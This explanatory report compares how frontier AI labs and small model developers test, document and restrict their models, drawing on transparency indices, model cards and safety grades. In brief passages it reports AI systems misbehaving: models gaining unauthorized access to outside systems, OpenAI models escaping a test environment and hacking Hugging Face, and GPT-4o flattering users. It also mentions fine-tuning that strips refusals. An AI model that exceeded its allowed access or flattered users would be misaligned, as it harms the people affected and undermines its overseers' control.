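# How safety practices differ between frontier AI labs and small model developers

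## What separates a frontier lab from a small developer, and what can outsiders see?

Organisations of very different sizes build artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. A model learns from large amounts of text, pictures or other data, and its developer then releases it as an online service or as files for others to download. The biggest developers employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on computing every few months. The smallest include university groups, firms of a few dozen people, and hobbyists who retrain a model that someone else built. Any of them can release a model that helps a user do harm or misbehaves in ways nobody intended, so each has to decide how much to test beforehand, what to block and what to tell the public. Their decisions differ a good deal, but whether those differences can be attributed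 to size depends on what "small" means and how much of a developer's conduct outsiders can see.

### What "small" means

A developer can be small in revenue, staff, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), model abilities, or number of users. Developers are small by some of these measures but not others more often than one might expect.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a large company. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of that year, according to the prospectus for its share sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Over the same six months, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times what it spent on personnel (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had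 revenue of about $50 billion a year by the end of September (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported*).

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, looks small by comparison. The business news site KrASIA put its team at about 300 people around the time of its K2.5 model, and reported that people inside the company say it builds competitive models with about 1% of the computing resources of larger peers. Its annual recurring revenue, a gauge of future yearly sales, reached $300 million in June 2026, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic was taking in that much every three or four days. Yet in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable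 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Investors also treat Moonshot as a large company. It raised more than $2 billion in May, and by September a funding round valued it at $50 billion, below its Chinese rivals DeepSeek (about $74 billion) and Z.ai ($66 billion), according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot may be short of safety specialists today, but with that backing it can afford to hire them.

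Midjourney, which sells an image generator, has very few employees and a very large number of users. The available figures are rough. According to Everything-PR's *Midjourney* (2026), a profile on a public-relations trade site, the company has $500 million in revenue, about 100 employees and 21 million members on the chat platform Discord, some of whom may be inactive. If that is right, its revenue per employee is about $5 million, not far below the $6.6 million that Fried (2026) gave for Anthropic in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. A flaw in Midjourney's image filter could affect millions of people, even though the company is small.

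Outsiders have much less information about training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers yearly on what they make public, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least. It also notes that AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that builds language models for businesses, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP but did not disclose the figure again in 2025. This lack of disclosure is awkward because several laws use training compute to determine which developers they cover.

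### Five groups of developers

Since no single measure will do, a sensible grouping has to mix resources with the capability of the models.

| Group | What its members have in common | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Their models are among the most capable in the world at release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Other large companies | They have large resources, often from other businesses, and build their own models | Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Amazon, IBM |
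| Near-frontier challengers | They are smaller companies whose models trail the frontier by months | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Small model developers | They train or substantially modify their own models with far less revenue, staff and computing power than a frontier lab | AI21 Labs, Writer, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs, Lightricks |
| Research groups and modifiers | They build models for study, or retrain models that others have released | University laboratories, the nonprofit EleutherAI, hobbyists |

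Fortune (2026) similarly distinguishes established Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, from startups such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. The challengers are the hardest to classify because some have the headcount and revenue of a small developer but capabilities close to those of the frontier labs. A dangerous ability in a model is no less dangerous when the company that trained it is small. The challengers also grow quickly. Moonshot's recurring revenue, for example, rose by half between April and June 2026.

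IBM poses the opposite problem. Its language models are modest, so sorting developers by capability might group it with AI21 Labs. But IBM is a giant global software and consulting company that can draw on lawyers, compliance staff and security teams it employs for other reasons. It also scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest in the index's history. Counting it as small would raise the average of the small developers that Wan and colleagues scored (AI21 Labs, Writer and Midjourney) from about 51 to about 62, and would suggest that thorough documentation is cheap. IBM's score shows how much a rich company can document when it wants to, so it doesn't indicate what a firm of 100 people can afford.

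### Closed models and downloadable weights

A closed model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a partner cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, also called weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Although people often call these models "open source", *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers don't release the training data or the training pipeline.

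Whether a developer publishes its model's weights determines much of what it can do about safety, whatever its staff or budget. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, scan their requests for signs of abuse and close accounts, while a developer that has published weights cannot observe what people do with their own copies. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Fried reported that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. Anthropic could make the estimate because the requests passed through its service, though it found many of the violations only afterwards.

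A closed provider can fix a safety problem for every user at once by changing the model or the filters around it. When the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected version, it protects only those who choose to install it. People who run open-weight models can also switch the filters off, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models in this way.

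Closed and open-weight models differ most in whether they can be recalled, and OpenAI has released both kinds. After it updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Despite its size, OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Governments face the same limit. The US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, but no authority could withdraw every downloaded copy of K3.

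A company can both publish a model's weights and sell access through its own service, as Moonshot does with Kimi. On that service, Moonshot keeps the controls of a closed provider. It has also been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model, and those companies could screen their own customers' requests. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. Open release also benefits safety by letting researchers examine the model itself without asking its developer for access. For example, the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

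### What the public evidence can prove

For a closed model, outsiders depend much more on what people write about it. The most common document is the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, performance and limits. A model card is good evidence of what the developer was willing to state at release, but it often has too little detail to explain a result. For instance, some developers filter dangerous material out of their training data, which has worked in some cases and failed in others. Casper and colleagues found it hard to make precise comparisons between these attempts because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used for the filtering.

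Frontier labs usually write a longer document, called a system card, that reports safety tests and describes the safeguards around the model. A system card that gives a test's method and results is fairly strong evidence that the test took place, since staff, rivals and regulators could expose a fabricated test. It is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the developer chose the tests and judged the results.

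A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can later compare the developer's conduct with this commitment, but the framework itself cannot show that the developer kept it. Some documents with "framework" in their titles make no such commitment. The open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, for example, is advice to the whole field. Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The two organisations recommend, among other things, that developers of open-weight models act on warning signs at a lower level of capability than closed providers do, since they cannot intervene after release. The document shows that people at Z.ai, a near-frontier challenger, have thought the problem through, but not which tests Z.ai runs on its own models.

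Outside evaluations come from government institutes, academics, nonprofits and security companies. They are the best public evidence of how a model behaves, at least under test conditions, but they reveal little about a developer's internal decisions. Evaluators can download an open-weight model and test it directly, but for a closed model they must use the public service or negotiate deeper access. Such agreements can create financial risk for the developer. Franzen reported that some of Anthropic's contracts with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. A developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue would have good reason to refuse those terms.

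Incident reports may come from the developer, a victim, a journalist or a regulator. One sound report proves that something went wrong at least once, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer is, because a company with more users, closer monitoring and more press attention will accumulate more of them. Disclosure also depends on whether a company sells shares to the American public, since it must then tell investors about its material risks. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Most small developers never write a prospectus.

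Outsiders learn of some safeguards only through the press. In October 2026, China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (孙, 2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately limited the new Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Outside testers would need to determine whether such a limit survives when users retrain a model.

A developer may follow a practice that no public document mentions. The 2024 transparency index gives some idea of how often this happens. Its researchers asked companies to submit reports, whereas a year earlier they had relied on public information, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha, the new information accounted for roughly half of the points they earned. Some of it was directly relevant to safety, such as how companies enforce their usage policies. These small companies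 had been doing things, or at least knew things, that they had not made public. Silence from a small developer is therefore weak evidence of neglect, though somewhat stronger if researchers have asked the developer directly and received no answer.

### Three things easily mistaken for size

Even good evidence can mislead, because three other differences between developers tend to vary with size. Any of them can produce a gap in safety practices that looks like an effect of size.

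Open weights are the most obvious reason a small developer may publish less about enforcement than a frontier lab without being careless. A frontier lab might publish figures on the abusive accounts it has closed while a small developer publishes none. If most people run the small developer's model on their own machines, it has no accounts to close for them, and more staff would not change that. It is fairer to compare its open model with a large company's open-weight release, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, or to compare the frontier lab's service with the small developer's own online service.

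Country is harder to separate from size, because the three frontier labs belong to American companies while most of the prominent challengers are Chinese. If DeepSeek's usage policies are thinner than OpenAI's, the reason could be country rather than size. Wan and colleagues found that US companies score slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclose more about matters such as usage policies. But neither size nor country fully explains differences in transparency, because the less transparent open-weight developers include Alibaba, which is large, and Meta, which is American, as well as DeepSeek.

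Openness also seems to depend on who a developer's customers are. The top three companies in the 2025 index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, while Midjourney, which sells to the public, shares the bottom score with xAI. Small developers therefore look more open than Google if AI21 Labs and Writer represent them, and less open if Midjourney does. Business customers are a likely reason for the difference, since a bank or hospital can demand documentation before it signs a contract and an individual subscriber cannot. It isn't always obvious which kind of customer a developer depends on. Many people know Moonshot for its Kimi chatbot, but by July 2026 enterprise customers who connect their own software to its models accounted for 70% of its revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026).

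## What do developers of each size publish about safety?

In the 2025 Transparency Index, the widest comparison of what developers publish, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles misuse. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, and the average score was 41.

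Two team members scored each company separately and agreed on 89.4% of their decisions. The team then sent each company its draft scores and invited corrections or further disclosures, which raised the average total score by 9.7 points. No newer edition has appeared, so the scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Both labs have since replaced those models.

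### Total scores by size

The companies fall into three clusters by score. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78. The middle seven, including all three frontier labs, average 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. Sorting the same scores by the groups from the previous section shows that each cluster mixes companies of very different sizes.

| Group | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
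| Frontier labs | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 | 41 |
| Other large companies | IBM 95, Amazon 39, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, xAI 14 | 41 |
| Near-frontier challengers | DeepSeek 32, Mistral 18 | 25 |
| Small model developers | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Midjourney 14 | 51 |

Scores vary much more among small developers, where 58 points separate Writer from Midjourney, than among frontier labs, where the highest and lowest are 11 points apart. The small developers' average of 51 therefore doesn't represent any of them well. It also depends heavily on which companies the team happened to score. If a second company like Midjourney took Writer's place, the average would be 31.

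Wan and colleagues compared established technology firms with startups and reported averages of 46.4 and 35.6. The first figure matches the published totals only without xAI, which they list among the established firms. With xAI included, established firms average 41 and startups 40. Their startup group includes Anthropic and OpenAI, so even a real gap would be weak evidence about small developers.

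Index scores can also change quickly. Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team. Changes to the indicators may explain some of the drop, because the team rewrote most of them for 2025 and made several stricter. But Meta also published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, and neither company had shrunk or lost enough money to explain such a drop.

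Taking part in the Index seems to help a company's score. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs and Writer were among the seven that agreed in 2025, while the Index team compiled the reports on Midjourney and Anthropic from public documents. AI21 Labs gained 19 points when it responded to its draft scores, more than any other company. Its draft total must have been 47, about the same as Anthropic's final score.

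AI21 Labs' score partly reflects its willingness to answer a long questionnaire, though its disclosures are still real and anyone can now read them. Stability AI, a small developer of image models, never replied to the team, and neither did Z.ai. One company that declined said its staff were too busy to prepare a report. The small developers in the Index are therefore probably more forthcoming than small developers in general.

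### Scores on safety topics alone

A company can earn a high total score for disclosure without saying much about safety. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its training data, and Anthropic earned 3. Writer earned all nine points for disclosing its computing power, compared with none for Anthropic. Writer also disclosed that its model cost about $7–8 million to build. This information is useful to researchers and to people whose work ended up in the training data, but readers can learn little from it about whether the model could help someone do harm.

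Three of the Index's topics bear more directly on safety. Five indicators cover risks, including which ones the company considered, whether it tested for them before release and whom it hired to evaluate them. Five more cover mitigations, the measures a company takes to reduce those risks. Seven cover monitoring after release, including how the company handles reports of flaws and whether it discloses misuse. The points below are converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues report.

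| Company | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Monitoring (of 7) | Total (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier labs** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Other large companies** | | | | |
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Near-frontier challengers** | | | | |
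| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Small model developers** | | | | |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Writer | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two more open small companies lose their lead over the frontier labs on these topics. AI21 Labs beat Anthropic by 20 points on the whole Index but only ties with it here, and Writer, which beat OpenAI by 37 points overall, trails it by two. Wan and colleagues observed that smaller companies tend to be more willing to explain how they build their models, while the large American developers often put their greater resources into writing policies.

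Size and wealth don't guarantee disclosure about safety. AI21 Labs and Writer published more about safety than Google did, and Alibaba and xAI earned no more points than Midjourney. Google was also late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

Writer did best on monitoring, with six of the seven points. Companies can meet most of the monitoring indicators by publishing a policy or a procedure, such as a way for outsiders to report a flaw or a promise not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. A company of a few hundred people can write these without running any experiments. Results from risk tests are much rarer. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which help sell the models, but only AI21 Labs,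 Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies don't publish these results partly because reporting a risk could expose them to lawsuits.

### A frontier lab and two small companies, item by item

The individual indicators show more precisely where a small developer's documentation falls short. The table compares Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 4 with AI21 Labs' disclosures about Jamba 1.6 and Writer's about Palmyra X5. It covers everything the Index team accepted as public, including system cards, model cards and the reports that AI21 Labs and Writer submitted.

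| Does the developer disclose… | Anthropic | AI21 Labs | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| results of its own risk tests at release? | Yes | Yes | No |
| which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests? | No | No | No |
| a list of its mitigations? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| which risk each mitigation addresses? | Yes | Yes | No |
| tests of how well the mitigations work? | Yes | No | No |
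| the code and prompts needed to repeat its capability tests? | No | Yes | No |
| basic facts such as the model's size and architecture? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the computing power used in the final training run? | No | No | Yes |
| a scheme that gives outside researchers free credits to use the model? | Yes | No | Yes |

AI21 Labs matches Anthropic on most of the safety items, but it did not publish evidence that its mitigations work. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM did. Producing this evidence takes testing as well as documentation, because the developer has to run the model with and without a safeguard, or attack the safeguard and count how often it fails. Without such evidence, a customer reading a list of mitigations can't tell a strong filter from a weak one.

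None of the three companies published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Of the 13 companies, only IBM did. However, outsiders can download Jamba and run new tests on it.

The yes-or-no format also makes the documents look more alike than they are, because a short set of results and a long, detailed one can both earn the point for risk tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.5, released in June 2024, had six pages of assessment, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). The newer card covers deployment risks and the model's honesty, and includes a psychologist's analysis.

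The biology tests alone can fill a dozen pages of a model card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, lists what one of Anthropic's 2025 cards reported about these tests. The card described tests from several outside organisations, including one of virology knowledge and one of whether the model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. It also gave human scores for comparison, the thresholds that would cause concern, and how Anthropic had set up the model, including versions trained without the usual refusals. These details let a reader judge whether a reassuring result might come from a test that was too easy or from the model refusing to answer.

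A long system card isn't necessarily candid, however. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found that the card overstated how far readers could verify its claims and understated how serious some declines in safety were. The reviewers found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, though they credited Anthropic with saying more about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into training data. A two-page card would be harder to fault in this way because it would make fewer claims that anyone could check.

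Outsiders may also find it harder to check the tests themselves. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses 60 system cards and a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks", meaning tests that outsiders cannot inspect. The episode's published outline gives no figures by developer, so it does not show whether small companies are part of the trend. Keeping test questions secret does prevent developers from training their models on them.

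### What open-weight developers write

The Index covers only 13 companies and leaves out nonprofits and universities. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, offers a much larger sample. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. The researchers searched each model card for safety-related keywords, based on a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST, and recorded whether it mentioned a licence and an acceptable-use policy (the developer's rules on what people may not do with the model).

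Almost every model (99.6%) had a model card of some kind, 75.2% had fields specific to safety, and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% cited an acceptable-use policy. The last figure would have been about 40% if the researchers had counted Alibaba's published usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. They excluded it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. This is reasonable, because a person who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists.

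Even a policy that users find may have little legal force. Most of the 500 models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with such a licence and that a court might not enforce the list. Meta avoids the problem by making its policy part of the Llama licence.

A model's popularity is a poor guide to how thorough its card is. In the study, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while Qwen cards contained few. All three companies are enormous, so a shortage of staff cannot explain the difference. The study doesn't sort developers by size. It also counts models rather than developers, so a company with dozens of popular models affects the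 results far more than a small one with a single model.

Keyword counts are also a weak measure of the safety information in a card. A card with the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" contains the right words but no test results. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consist of such general warnings and omit what the developer tested, how the model failed and under what conditions its safeguards broke down. Longer cards are more likely to contain a keyword. A developer could also get credit for text it copied from another model's card, or get none for test results it published in a separate technical report.

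The search found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the cards of 256 models, more than half of the sample. Developers are unlikely to have tested so many models for help with such weapons, so the percentages are best read as an upper limit on how many cards report anything useful about safety, except for cards that link to a fuller report elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues read the documents instead of counting words, though for far fewer models. In October 2025, they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a general-purpose model that year, and chose the most popular model from each. They added six image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. For each one, they checked whether the technical report or model card mentioned any of five safeguards suited to open weights:

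- filtering unsafe material out of the training data
- training the model to resist tampering, such as fine-tuning that removes its refusals
- testing how the model behaves after someone has tampered with it
- releasing the model in stages, so that problems can surface before everyone can download it
- making copies and modified versions of the model traceable

Of the 80 possible entries for the 16 models, 71 are "no mention". Eight of the other nine concern data filtering.

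| Group | Models | Mention data filtering | Mention another safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Gemma 3 (Google) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Other large companies | Qwen3 and Wan2.x (Alibaba), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Granite 3.3 (IBM), Phi-4 (Microsoft), EXAONE-Deep (LG), HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Near-frontier challengers | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
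| Small model developers | FLUX (Black Forest Labs), LTX-Video (Lightricks), Stable Diffusion 1.x and Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Research groups | LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Every developer here published its model's weights, so open release cannot explain the differences between them. Large companies report more about safety than small developers. IBM gave data filtering a whole section, and OpenAI published a separate paper on what happened when its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before release. Several large companies also offer guard models, which screen another model's inputs or outputs. Casper and colleagues left these out of their count because users can switch them off.

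But the gap between large and small developers is less clear than the table suggests. All four models from small companies make images or video, and Casper and colleagues chose them because people had already misused them. Stable Diffusion's report dates from 2021, when few developers wrote about safety. Large companies did only slightly better on their two image and video models, since Alibaba wrote one to three sentences on filtering and Tencent wrote nothing. The contrast is firmer among language models. Reports for four of the five models from other large companies mention filtering, while those from the challengers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, do not. Even so, DeepSeek and Z.ai may have filtered without reporting it.

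University groups and nonprofits often publish much more than companies about how they build their models. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 of the Index's indicators, using documents available up to August 2026. The indicators concern pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Fourteen releases came from projects that share their training data and code as well as their weights, such as OLMo, Marin and K2 (not Moonshot's Kimi K2). These averaged 16 points, and the lowest scored 14. The other 27, open-weight models from families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, averaged 5 points, and none scored above 10.

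Part of that gap exists because a project that shares its data and code automatically meets some of the indicators. The study also does not cover tests for dangerous abilities. Still, it shows that developers with far less money than Meta can document their training data in detail. The well-known companies are not catching up. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive models, even as its models grew more capable.

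### Do business customers explain the difference?

Size explains so little of the variation in the Index that the obvious alternative explanation is who the developer's customers are. Wan and colleagues call a developer a consumer company if it offers only a mobile app for consumers, a business company if it offers only a service that connects other firms' software to its model, and a hybrid if it offers both. The four business companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points, the seven hybrids 30, and the two consumer companies (Meta and Midjourney) 23.

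The totals allow a rough separation of customer type from company size. Among companies that sell only to businesses, the two large ones average 67 and the two small ones 69, so size makes almost no difference. The other large companies, including the frontier labs, average 32, and the only other small developer, Midjourney, scored 14. In both size groups, selling only to businesses goes with a much higher score. Open weights don't account for this, because Writer keeps its flagship model closed and still scored higher than AI21 Labs, which publishes its weights.

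Willingness to take part does not seem enough to explain why business-focused companies score well. All four wrote their own reports, but so did Google, OpenAI and Meta, which average only 36. Business customers also have a reason to use their bargaining power, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM appeals to this concern by advertising the safety and governance of its models.

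Amazon is the main reason to doubt that companies selling to businesses score higher. It sells its model to businesses but scored 39, below both Google and Anthropic. Without IBM, there is no evidence of the pattern among large companies. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, perhaps because it gives customers the information privately. Companies like this have no score, so the average for those selling to businesses may be too high.

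Having business customers also accounts for less of the difference in what companies publish about safety than in what they publish about data. On the 17 safety indicators, the business companies average 11.5 points and the hybrids 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic, both hybrids, match or beat every business company except IBM. Both have other reasons to publish about safety, since their models are among the most capable in the world and they have made public promises about how they will handle the risks. The rule for sorting companies is also crude, since Moonshot would count as a hybrid because of its Kimi chatbot, although most of its revenue comes from businesses.

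Chae and colleagues found that downloads on Hugging Face made almost no difference to a model's documentation, which fits the idea that developers provide documentation only when buyers ask for it. People who download a free model sign no contract and have little power to demand anything from its developer. If bargaining power matters, a few large customers should do more to improve a model card than a million downloads would. A small developer that gives its model away may therefore face little pressure to document it, however many people use it.

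## What do they test before release, and who can stop a release?

How much a developer publishes does not reliably show how much it tests or whether the results affect its release decisions. Pre-release practice includes which tests a developer runs, who outside the company takes part, and whether anyone has the authority to hold a model back. There is less public evidence on these points than on documentation, and most of it concerns the same dozen or so companies.

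### The steps before a frontier release

A frontier lab usually starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers might give the model a program with a known flaw and ask it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. Otherwise, the model may have failed because it refused the task, lacked the right tools or ran out of time. A longer time limit alone can raise the score. According to its model card, Z.ai's open-weight model *GLM-5.3* completed 105 of 869 exploit-writing tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit.

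Some labs also run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. A lab may give outside experts access before release, ask a third party to check its own evaluations, or pay people who report flaws. Together, these steps make up the six risk assessment indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades large AI companies. Finally, the lab compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework and decides whether to release, restrict or hold back the model.

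Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model with the 200-page system card, is an example of a restricted release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser and write working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start on attackers. But Anthropic chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself, so although the case shows that a careful lab can restrict a release, it doesn't show that anyone could have forced it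 to.

A lab can also act on a threshold long before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reported that the company kept testing Astra but paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began to monitor all use of the model and tightened its test environments. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that wider release would have to wait. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the company's evidence as preliminary. OpenAI therefore acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

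Pausing internal work makes sense because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely.

At the frontier labs, senior executives seem to hold the power to stop a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Both companies have many safety staff, but neither has shown publicly that those staff can overrule the people responsible for revenue.

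### What challengers and small developers report

Z.ai's card for *GLM-5.3* documents its benchmarks carefully. It gives software versions, time limits and the number of runs, and describes how Z.ai kept the model from cheating on some of them. Three of the benchmarks measure the ability to find or exploit security flaws, so they could serve as dangerous-capability evaluations, but Z.ai presents them as achievements. Z.ai also says the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", and safety frameworks exist to deal with that kind of surprise. The card has no threshold at which a score would cause concern, no test of how often the model refuses malicious requests and no results on biological or chemical weapons.

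The other challengers report even less, as the Transparency Index showed for DeepSeek and Mistral. Among the small developers in that index, only AI21 Labs published results of its own risk tests. AI21 Labs, Writer and Midjourney have not published thresholds like the one OpenAI applied to Astra.

That omission matters less for AI21 Labs than for Z.ai. A company whose model trails the frontier by a year or more can often infer from tests of stronger models that its own poses little risk of the most extreme harms. Z.ai cannot rely on this inference. In August, Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai had reported GLM-5.3 scoring slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but well below it at turning them into attacks.

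### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the Summer 2026 edition of its Safety Index in July. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gathered public documents and news reports and sent each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas. Three of those areas relate most directly to testing and to who can stop a release.

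| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier labs** | | | | |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C- | C (2.01) |
| **Other large companies** | | | | |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | F | F (0.65) |
| **Near-frontier challengers** | | | | |
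| Z.ai | F | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
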